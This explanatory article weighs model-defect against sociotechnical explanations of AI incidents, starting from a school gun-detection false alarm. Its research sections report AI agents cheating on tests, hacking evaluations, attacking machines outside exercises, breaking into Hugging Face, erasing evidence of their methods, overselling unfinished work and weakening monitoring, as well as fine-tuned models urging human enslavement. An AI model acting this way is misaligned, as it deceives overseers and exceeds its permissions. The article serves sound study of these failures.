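# Technical and sociotechnical explanations of AI incidents

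## What AI incidents are and what it means to explain one

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system is linked to harm or near-harm, such as a driver-assistance system steering a car into a barrier or a face-matching program pointing police to the wrong man. People who study these incidents often disagree about where to look for the cause. Some start with defects in the model, the trained component that produced the bad output. Others start with the organizations that built, bought and supervised the technology, and the rules and incentives they worked under. The disagreement affects the remedy, because an investigator who blames the model will want its developer to retrain or withdraw it, while one who blames the organizational setting will want to change procedures or oversight.

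Two public registers supply widely used definitions. The AI Incident Database, an archive that draws largely on news reports, accepts an event if someone alleges harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment and the reports implicate an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a stricter definition, under which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems must have led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. It counts injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment. If harm was plausible but did not occur, the OECD calls the event an AI hazard.

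Neither body requires the AI system to be the main cause of the harm. The OECD's wording covers use as well as malfunction, so an incident can involve a system that ran exactly as its makers intended. The word "indirectly" also covers cases where several people acted between the output and the harm. Neither register is a complete or neutral sample, and an entry in either shows that someone has connected an AI system with a harm but does not establish why the harm occurred.

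Both registers list an incident on 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Armed police handcuffed a sixteen-year-old, Taki Allen, after gun-detection software flagged him while he held a bag of crisps. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* describes an alleged false positive that prompted a police search. The reason given for listing the case in the OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025) is that the mistaken alert "directly led to" the handcuffing and search. The OECD does not present the contents of its monitor as its official view. Both descriptions treat the alert as the cause of the police response, but school staff had reviewed and cancelled it more than 15 minutes before the first officer arrived.

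### The alert at Kenwood High School

The software comes from Omnilert, a Virginia company, and scans footage from ordinary security cameras for visible guns. The school district has used it since 2023, and it covers about 9,500 cameras. When the software detects a possible weapon, Omnilert's staff check the image and forward it to the district's safety office. Staff there either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nobody should act on it. Principals and other administrators receive the same alerts, but only for their awareness.

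Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline of the evening. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two district safety officials and a liaison from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 Kenwood's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer who works with the school. Because the school day had ended, the officer called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police found no gun.

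Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after complaints and issued its report in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner, a local news organization, quoted the findings at length. The investigators concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near hip or pocket level. They found that it had not mistaken the bag itself for a gun. An Omnilert spokesperson had given a different account of what the model responded to, saying that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun.

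The investigators gave more detail about the cancellation. Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the picture. The investigators wrote that zooming in on a phone screen like this "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the software on, but it produced no attendance logs, so the investigators could not verify this. They also found the district had given no individual training. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the investigators' finding that the district loses control over alert notifications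 once the police become involved.

Allen and three friends whom police detained with him sued in November 2026, and their claims remain allegations. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports their claims that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90 per cent, that the three reviewing officials recognized the object as a bag of crisps, and that more than ten minutes later the principal took a screenshot from the original alert and sent it to the resource officer. Their lawyer, Lon Engel, went further in an interview for WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, saying that the principal overrode the cancellation. The suit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but failed to review it before drawing their guns. "Overrode" does not fit well with the principal's account to the inspector general. The cause was a decision if she knew of the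 cancellation and called anyway, but it was at least partly the way she was notified if she never saw it.

### Model, system and deployment context

In the Kenwood case, the model is the trained detector, which estimates whether camera images show a gun. The AI system is the model plus the components around it: the camera feeds, Omnilert's checking service, the text messages and app that deliver alerts, and the separate text that announces a cancellation. (In a chatbot, the corresponding components would include the developer's standing instructions, the tools the model can call and the filters on its answers.) The deployment context includes the district's safety office, the principal, the practice of calling the precinct after hours, and the way police respond when someone reports a weapon. The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, but Omnilert's human checkers belong with the system because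 their check is part of the alert service the company supplies.

A failure earlier the same year shows why the distinction is useful. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student and then himself while Omnilert's gun detection software was running in the school. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the gun never came into view of the cameras that had gun detection switched on. The model never received an image of the gun, so retraining it would have changed nothing that day, whereas placing the cameras differently might have. Saying only that "the AI missed the gun" does not distinguish the model from its setting.

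In the debate over AI incidents, "technical" refers to the model. It excludes ordinary software faults, such as a crashed server or a misaddressed message, which engineers can often trace to a particular instruction or setting and correct. A detector's tendency to report guns that aren't there comes from training, and there may be no single faulty line of code behind it. The overlooked cancellation text is harder to classify. It involved software but not the model, and the problem arose between the notification and a principal who was enlarging a picture on a phone. Analysts who favour sociotechnical explanations would therefore classify it as sociotechnical.

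### Contributing factors, root causes and fault

A contributing factor is a condition that made an incident possible, more likely or worse, without being its only cause. The usual way to identify one is the counterfactual test. Under this test, a factor made a difference if the incident would not have happened had that factor alone been different.

At Kenwood, the false detection passes the test because without it there would have been no alert and no reason to call the police. The principal's call also passes, because the safety staff had already closed the alert and nobody else was acting on it. The test does not rank the two. The after-hours arrangement is less clear. If the alert had come at noon, the resource officer might have gone to look at Allen himself, or he might still have asked for armed support. The result also depends on what the analyst substitutes for the factor. "A different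 model" could mean a perfect one, or the same one with a stricter threshold for raising an alert, which might have missed a real gun on another day. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal measures for dividing causation among several factors, but none has settled the matter.

A root cause is the factor that investigators treat as most fundamental. They often reach it by asking "why" repeatedly, and the answer depends on which path they follow. Police came because the principal called; she called because she had not seen the cancellation; she had not seen it because of how the texts appeared on her phone, and perhaps because nobody had trained her individually. Another investigator could say that police came because there was an alert, there was an alert because the detector misread a hand, and the detector misread the hand because its makers had tuned it to catch anything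 that might be a gun. Every step in both chains is plausible, and neither chain has an obvious stopping point. The first investigator, for example, could go on to ask why the district trained people so little. For this reason, some safety researchers doubt that most accidents have a single root cause.

Legal fault is a separate matter. A court finds negligence if a person or organization failed in a duty of care and that failure caused the damage. Under product liability, many legal systems also hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective product without proof of carelessness. In WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, Engel described the students' case as a mixture of civil rights, negligence and product liability claims, so a court could find several defendants liable on different grounds, or none. A contributing factor need not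 be anybody's fault. Omnilert said that the image its staff checked closely resembled a gun, and if that is right, the resemblance helped to cause the incident even if the checker took all reasonable care.

### The two explanations

A model-defect explanation attributes an incident mainly to a property of the model. The strong form is the claim that model flaws are the main cause of incidents in general, and that good procedures around a flawed model only reduce or postpone the harm. The moderate form is the claim that, even if organizations contribute, perhaps heavily, the model is the better place to intervene because one correction can reach every site where it runs.

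Someone who reads the Kenwood case this way starts at 7:04 p.m., because every later step was a response to a gun that did not exist. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* points out that Omnilert had advertised its product as able to tell guns from objects such as phones and hand tools, and here it failed at that task. Izzy Patoka, a county councilman, stated this view most bluntly when he called the event "a complete failure of the AI system" (ArcaMax, 2025). Evidence from other places that use such products supports a more moderate version. Undark reports that hundreds of school buildings have some kind of AI weapons detection and that a system elsewhere mistook a clarinet for a gun. A better detector would help all of a vendor's customers, whereas a new protocol in Baltimore County would help only that county.

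The inspector general's figures need careful interpretation as evidence against the model. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. The students' suit restates this as a false-positive rate above 99 per cent, but an alert that needs no police call can still be correct, as when a camera detects a police officer's own pistol. Engel puts the number of false positives in the county at 12 a day, which across 9,500 cameras is roughly one per camera every two years. A detector can err that rarely on each camera and still be wrong in nearly every alert, because guns in schools are far rarer than harmless objects. Whether such a detector is defective depends on what one expects of it and on what happens to people when it is wrong.

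A sociotechnical explanation places the main cause of an incident in the relations between technology, people, organizations and institutions. The strong version is that these relations matter more than the model, because every model makes errors at some rate and the setting in which it is used determines which errors cause harm. The moderate version is that the setting is the better place to intervene, however much the model contributed, because an organization can change a procedure within weeks but nobody can supply a model that never errs.

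By 7:06, human reviewers at Kenwood had correctly dismissed the alert. On this reading, the failure was that the district had no reliable way to make the cancellation stop the response. The alert had gone to fifteen people, though only a few had authority to act on it. The cancellation reached the principal as a separate text that she could miss, and her call set off a police response outside the safety office's control. By the time officers set out, the dismissed alert had become a report of a person with a weapon. Omnilert's own position is close to this. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, both the company and the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, maintained that the technology had worked as intended by sending a possible threat to humans for review. After the students sued, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome and that "a canceled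 alert must stay canceled".

The moderate forms leave more room for agreement than the strong ones. An analyst could think the false detection was the main cause and still conclude that the cheapest protection is a rule against acting on cancelled alerts. Another could mainly blame the district but think a more accurate detector would do more good, because tired or frightened people will keep missing messages whatever the rule.

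Allen is Black, and the question of racial bias divides in a similar way. The inspector general's office found no bias in the software. According to the Banner, its reason was that the software responds only to a moving object and does not consider race or gender. But a detector that never receives a person's race as an input can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others if its training images represented them unevenly. Comparing error rates across groups would be a better test. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejected the finding and also asked whether the principal would have called anyone if the boys had been white. Testing the detector can't answer that question, because it concerns the people who handled the alert.

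The inspector general's recommendations all concerned the setting. The office told the district to review how many people receive alerts, to have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and to train school executives and police twice a year. The students want a court to stop the district from using Omnilert until its training and protocols improve. These choices fit the moderate sociotechnical position but are only modest evidence for it, because the inspector general was advising a school district, which can rewrite its own alert protocol but cannot retrain a vendor's model.

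## The case that defects in models are the main cause

The claim that AI incidents come mainly from flaws in models grew out of machine-learning research. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers give a system the wrong objective, take too little care over how it learns, or make other mistakes in building it. They thought researchers could study the underlying problems in ordinary systems. Public discussion of AI accidents at the time focused on scenarios involving superintelligent machines, which they thought invited needless speculation.

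An objective here is a score that training pushes a model to increase. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where things go wrong. Designers may choose a score that rewards harmful behaviour, so that even a perfect learner would cause damage. They may know what they want but be unable to check it often, for example because each check requires asking a person. Or they may have the right score but train the model on too little data, or on data unlike the conditions it will meet later. They illustrate these problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the score doesn't account for vases. If it earns reward for an office free of mess, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. A robot that learned to clean offices might use methods that are dangerous in a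 factory.

A robot's designer could subtract points for broken vases, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) suggested looking for a general solution, since avoiding damage matters in many tasks and a robot that learned to do so in one might also do so in others. Later arguments for blaming the model rely on a similar idea, that a single flaw can cause many different accidents, which one correction can prevent. However, the paper is a research agenda and does not try to measure how often such flaws cause real incidents or how they compare with bad management as a cause.

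### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It has become a practical concern as developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result of the model's work, such as whether its code passes a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the program scores them, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the program checks only the result, an attempt that finds the answer key scores as well as one that solves the problem. When the answer key is easier to find than the solution, training will strengthen the habit of looking for the key, and the model can carry that habit into tasks outside training.

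In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describes how an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. He also warns that developers may accidentally train models to evade monitoring. If a monitor catches only some shortcuts during training, the model is still rewarded for the shortcuts it misses.

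Reward hacking has typically been harmless, according to the summary of earlier research in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). It becomes more serious when an agent can reach other people's computers. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models had to find hidden strings inside simulated computer systems. All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, broke the rules in some runs without being prompted to, at rates from 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Common tactics included searching the internet for solutions and attacking machines outside the exercise. One model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure. AISI had misconfigured that task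 so that it had no proper solution, so a fault in the setting also contributed. AISI cautions that "cheating" need not imply an intent to deceive.

### Confident falsehoods

Language models often state falsehoods confidently, an error researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They trace such errors to pretraining, when a model learns patterns from a large body of text, and attribute their persistence to post-training, when developers refine the model.

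For pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with judging one. In their test, half the statements are true ones drawn from the training text and half are plausible false ones picked at random. Any language model can be used to classify them, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E plausible false statements in total, the rule marks a statement "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and "invalid" otherwise.

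Suppose that this rule wrongly marks a fraction f of the false statements as valid. There are f × E of these, each with a probability above 1/E, so the model must produce false statements at least a fraction f of the time. Now suppose that the rule also wrongly marks a fraction g of the true examples as invalid. If the model's probabilities match the training text well overall, about a fraction g of its output must fall below the cut-off too. True statements can account for only a little of that output, because there are few of them and each has a very low probability there, so nearly all of the rest is false. Together the two kinds of mistake give an error rate of about f + g. Since each half of the test carries half the marks, f + g is twice the share of statements that the rule marks wrongly. The full result is:

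error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does. Both corrections are small for birthdays, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to keep δ low.

The result matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell from examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that models which predict text well should hallucinate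 even when trained on error-free data. Neither result means that a finished product must hallucinate, since a system that always answers "I don't know" states no falsehoods.

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to admit ignorance more often, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A model that guesses when unsure will tend to score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) links this incentive to guess with reward hacking, because the raters who guide post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers, and training on their ratings can reward confidence at the expense of accuracy.

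Kalai and colleagues call their own account of post-training "socio-technical", and their remedy is to change how the main benchmarks award points. Their work therefore only partly supports the model-defect explanation. The pretraining result shows that a well-trained model can produce falsehoods even when its developer has been careful, but these falsehoods persist largely because of what the research community has chosen to measure.

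### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Training a model for one undesirable behaviour can also produce others that the developer never trained for. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not tell the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave practically none.

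For comparison, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on similar insecure code, but with requests in which the user wanted the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't account for the first copy's broad misalignment. One plausible reading is that the original examples strengthened a general tendency to act against the user, and that writing insecure code was only one expression of it.

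Because of this mechanism, a narrow change to a model can cause failures in areas developers saw no reason to test. The researchers chose the questions and deliberately trained the model on harmful examples, so the 20 per cent figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. The effect varied between models and was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the open models they tried.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on a wider set of cases, many of them from real use. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, and to unpublished information about how staff used and monitored them. To assess whether agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission, METR gathered evidence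 that included incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents. METR took 18 from its own evaluations of participating companies' models and used an AI agent to find 24 in public documents. The companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 of the incidents, the agent both went beyond its task and did something deceptive. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that ignored an instruction to use particular software and then inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. In another case, an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole despite instructions not to cheat. No agent in the collection took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase its logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught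 every incident.

Agents also often cheated in apparently successful runs on METR's hardest tasks. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article from Secure AI Now, puts the share at 16 per cent of successful runs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives its figure as a minimum, covering runs in which the agent hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps outside artificial scenarios to gain long-term power. One would expect this pattern if reward hacking, which concerns the task at hand, were the main mechanism.

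The 44 incidents are an uneven sample of four developers. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports published with its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may appear so often because it publishes more. METR picked its own 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Companies could withdraw from the exercise without any announcement, and METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between them. The collection is good evidence that such behaviour occurs and takes many forms, but it can't show how often it occurs or whose models are worse.

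*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analysed 8,600 transcripts of coding agents doing everyday work, drawn from a public dataset and the researchers' own traffic. In the public dataset, 1.8 per cent of sessions contained a severe case of overselling, such as declaring an incomplete task done, and 1.9 per cent contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission.

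### The argument from recurrence

The main argument for the strong position draws on these findings and starts from the premise that the same failures recur under different organizations. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, all three gave wrong titles. AISI found cheating in every model it tested from two rival companies. The Center for AI Safety, using its CheatBench test, found cheating in models from several more, including Google and xAI. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* notes that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents since July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These companies have different managers, internal rules and release policies. Poor management could explain a failure at one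 of them, but it is a less convincing explanation when the same failure appears at all of them.

The next premise is that a developer supplies the same model, with the same traits, to every customer. If the model tends to invent facts, law firms, hospitals and schools all get that tendency, however carefully each has written its procedures. Customers can change how often it shows, but only if they know about it. Mazeika says, for example, that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes limit cheating.

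On this view, the trait explains the pattern. It stays much the same from case to case while users, procedures and organizations change, so it is the better candidate for a common cause. Similarly, an engineer who finds the same part broken in cars with very different owners examines the part before the owners' driving. Whether such a trait also counts as a defect in law is a separate question.

This argument explains failures better than it explains harm. Many of the cases above come from tests in which nobody was hurt, and whether a false statement injures someone depends on who relies on it and whether anyone checks it. The argument is also weaker if the companies are alike in the ways that matter. They compete for many of the same customers, train their models in similar ways and report results on many of the same benchmarks, so a defect their models share could have a shared institutional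 cause, such as the test scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe. Recurrence across companies is therefore good evidence against blaming one badly run company, but much weaker evidence against blaming the industry's incentives.

### Systems that do not work

Another argument for looking at the technology first is that much of it does not do its basic job. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars, journalists and policymakers often debate whether an AI system is fair or explainable without first asking whether it works. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 per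 cent. People can weigh the benefits of a working product against its harms, but Raji and colleagues maintain that a product that does not work should not be on the market.

They selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 from a database of over 800 compiled by journalism professionals, and used them to list the ways AI systems fail. Some systems attempt a task that no model could perform, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others have mistakes in design or implementation, or fail when they encounter unfamiliar conditions or deliberate attacks after release. The list also includes communication failures, in which a seller exaggerates what a product can do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reused the list for general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots.

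Raji and colleagues also blame the technology, but for almost the opposite reason from researchers who study misalignment. They argued that worrying about badly chosen objectives assumes the industry can build systems that carry out whatever objective it declares, and they called fears of losing control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature". That judgement looks wrong after what agents did at Hugging Face in 2026. But the argument about broken products does not depend on it, since a fraud detector that accuses innocent people is a problem however capable other systems have become.

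The 283 cases can't establish that technical failure causes most incidents, because Raji and colleagues kept only those in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They excluded failures in the surrounding infrastructure or environment. Not every failure on their list is a model's, either. They cite research showing that many "intelligent" systems in public agencies are simple models with hand-written rules, and selling a tool for an impossible task or continuing a programme after a failed pilot is a human decision. Raji and colleagues also recommend policy and organizational remedies. Their work is best read as a case for asking early whether the technology works, and organizational causes may still explain why anyone used it.

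### Company choices behind model traits

Companies decide what data to train on, what behaviour to reward and when to release a model, so a critic can describe every trait above as the result of a company decision. The differences between models support this objection. On CheatBench, the probability of cheating was 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78 per cent for xAI's Grok. If cheating were built into the technology, the figures would probably be closer together. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and attributed much of the variation to the training techniques used, including those meant to align the model with its developer's intentions.

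*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* compares the design of rewards to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe. If an employer pays staff for every account they open and the staff start opening fake ones, few people would think the staff were the whole explanation. By the same reasoning, an investigator who finds that a model tends to cheat still needs to examine how its rewards were designed.

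A defender of the model-defect explanation can accept all of this and still argue that people can best predict and correct the harm by addressing the defect itself. An investigator who knows that a developer rushed a release can infer little about whether the model will invent a drug dose or delete a file. Testers can estimate how often it does either, before release and under many conditions. Changes in the developer's management protect users only when they lead to a different model or to tighter controls around the existing one. Retraining the model also protects customers who never knew that the problem existed.

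The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs that reinforced it. They could search the training data for similar incidents, or remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes, which would apply the counterfactual test to training itself. A positive result would identify a trait that a developer could correct and the choice that produced it.

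The reply therefore supports the moderate form of the model-defect explanation better than the strong one. It gives a reason to intervene on the model even if the company's incentives are the deeper cause, but someone at the company still has to decide that the correction is worth making. The reply also depends on tests that measure the trait reliably, and reward hacking can undermine those tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of the length of task this model could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR took some comfort from how obvious the cheating was, but warned that if later models misbehave far less in tests, evaluators may have to consider the possibility that those models have learned to avoid detection.

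## The case that organizations and institutions are the main cause

Even a perfectly reliable test of a model would measure only the model, not the setting that sociotechnical explanations emphasize. Much of the reasoning behind these explanations comes from research on fairness in machine learning, where some scholars argued that the field had defined the problem too narrowly.

### Five abstraction traps

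Computer scientists use abstraction to keep problems manageable, describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) objected to abstracting fairness this way. They consider fairness a property of social and legal systems such as courts, not of the tools inside them. They described five "abstraction traps", errors that come from analyzing the model without the social setting that determines the outcome.

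Their main example is a pretrial risk score. A judge must decide whether to release an arrested person, set bail or keep the person in jail until trial. A model estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court hearing, and the judge receives the estimate as a recommendation.

The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A vendor might guarantee that racial disparity in its risk scores stays below a certain level, but a judge decides whom to detain. Suppose the model rates 30 per cent of Black defendants and 30 per cent of white defendants as high-risk. If the judge detains all the high-risk Black defendants but only half of the high-risk white defendants, the court detains 30 per cent of Black defendants and 15 per cent of white defendants, even though the scores still meet the vendor's guarantee.

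Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting that doesn't match its assumptions. Programmers value reusable code, and the same method can sort loan applicants, job candidates or defendants. Even two courts in the same country may differ enough that a score suited to one misleads judges in the other. Selbst and colleagues compare this with the light bulbs and generators that French engineers developed for West Africa, which the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied. The equipment failed partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.

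The formalism trap is the assumption that a mathematical definition can capture all of what fairness means. Journalists at ProPublica criticized COMPAS, a commercial risk score, because its error rates differed between racial groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was fair because its accuracy was equal across groups. Mathematics can show that two definitions conflict, but not which one a court should use. An employer who wrongly shortlists a candidate wastes an interview, whereas a judge who wrongly treats a defendant as dangerous may keep an innocent person in jail. Fairness also depends on procedure, such as whether a defence lawyer can challenge the score, which error rates don't measure.

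A score can also change the court that adopts it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent a private company's influence, and their habits may shift as the scores become familiar. Defendants may learn to lie on the questionnaire used to calculate the score, for instance about how many of their friends have been arrested. After an election, a new government might keep more people in jail by using a tool that was meant to reduce detention.

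Finally, the solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best remedy may not involve technology. If the aim is to jail fewer people before trial, a legislature could require courts to release most defendants charged with non-violent crimes. A team that starts with a model and then considers its social context never has to compare the model with that option. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest that designers consider solutionism first and framing last.

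Their paper is about fairness, not accidents, so its argument only partly applies here. Judging whether a court detains people fairly requires looking at the court, but one can tell that a face-matching program picked the wrong man without knowing what the police did next. The framing trap is the part that applies most directly to incidents. At Kenwood, for example, measuring the detector's accuracy could not have revealed that a principal might miss the text cancelling an alert.

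### "AI safety is not a model property"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, extended the point to language models in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. They started from the premise that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on how someone uses it. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a dangerous link or attachment, may contain only a reminder of a coming deadline and a request to click, and an honest company could send the same text.

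Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the information to tell malicious uses from legitimate ones. The malicious part of a phishing attack is the web page or attachment, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model. A developer therefore can't train the model to refuse only phishing emails, and training it to refuse all similar emails would also block marketing and other ordinary correspondence. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model. An email scanner, for instance, can check where a link leads.

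They make a similar argument about disinformation. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still aid disinformation by accurately summarizing news stories for someone who then added misleading context. They cite research that found true but misleading material on social media was far more influential than false material, increasing vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much.

The argument depends on how much people would lose if a model refused every request of a given kind. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, because no context makes these acceptable. They first treated sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the subject agreed. Many developers make their models refuse all requests for nudity anyway, and Narayanan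 and Kapoor consider the benefit worth the loss. So a safeguard inside the model can be worth having even when the model lacks the relevant facts, if people lose little when it refuses.

A direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or deployment context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor allowed exceptions and did not think work on models was useless.

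A larger limitation for explaining incidents is that the essay mainly concerns misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor thought their argument applied "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking, and said that studying models makes sense when people rely on flawed legal or medical advice. Missing context doesn't explain why a chatbot invents the title of a dissertation, because the title is wrong no matter who asks or why.

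### Alignment problems in real cases

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) is about accidents. Raji and Dobbe took three of the problems that Amodei and colleagues had defined and looked for real cases that fitted the definitions.

Safe exploration is the problem of preventing harm while a system is still learning. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman crossing outside a crosswalk after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber was testing the car because it expected failures, and had hired an operator to take over when they occurred. The operator was looking at a phone, and managers rarely reviewed operators' behavior, although they could.

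The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, formally found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It treated Uber's weak oversight, which it traced to the company's safety culture, as a contributing factor. Raji and Dobbe overstate this finding when they say the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. The NTSB did look well beyond the software, but its finding gives more weight to the operator's conduct than their account does.

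A Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 shows a limit of another idea from alignment research, that people should always be able to interrupt an automated system. The car did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky and did not brake. The driver could have overridden it at any time, but he had come to rely on it too heavily and was not ready to step in. The NTSB found that the car's method of checking whether he was engaged, by monitoring his handling of the steering wheel, was ineffective.

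Raji and Dobbe's example of harmful side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Plaintiffs in a class action over the contest accused Netflix of exposing customers' private viewing records. The harm came from how Netflix sought a better model, before any model from the contest had recommended a film.

Their last case concerns scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system when each check takes a lot of time or money. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center spent $62 million over five years on a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new cancer drug based on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines in response, but so few cases could not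 change Watson's recommendations. The programme closed without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on real patients.

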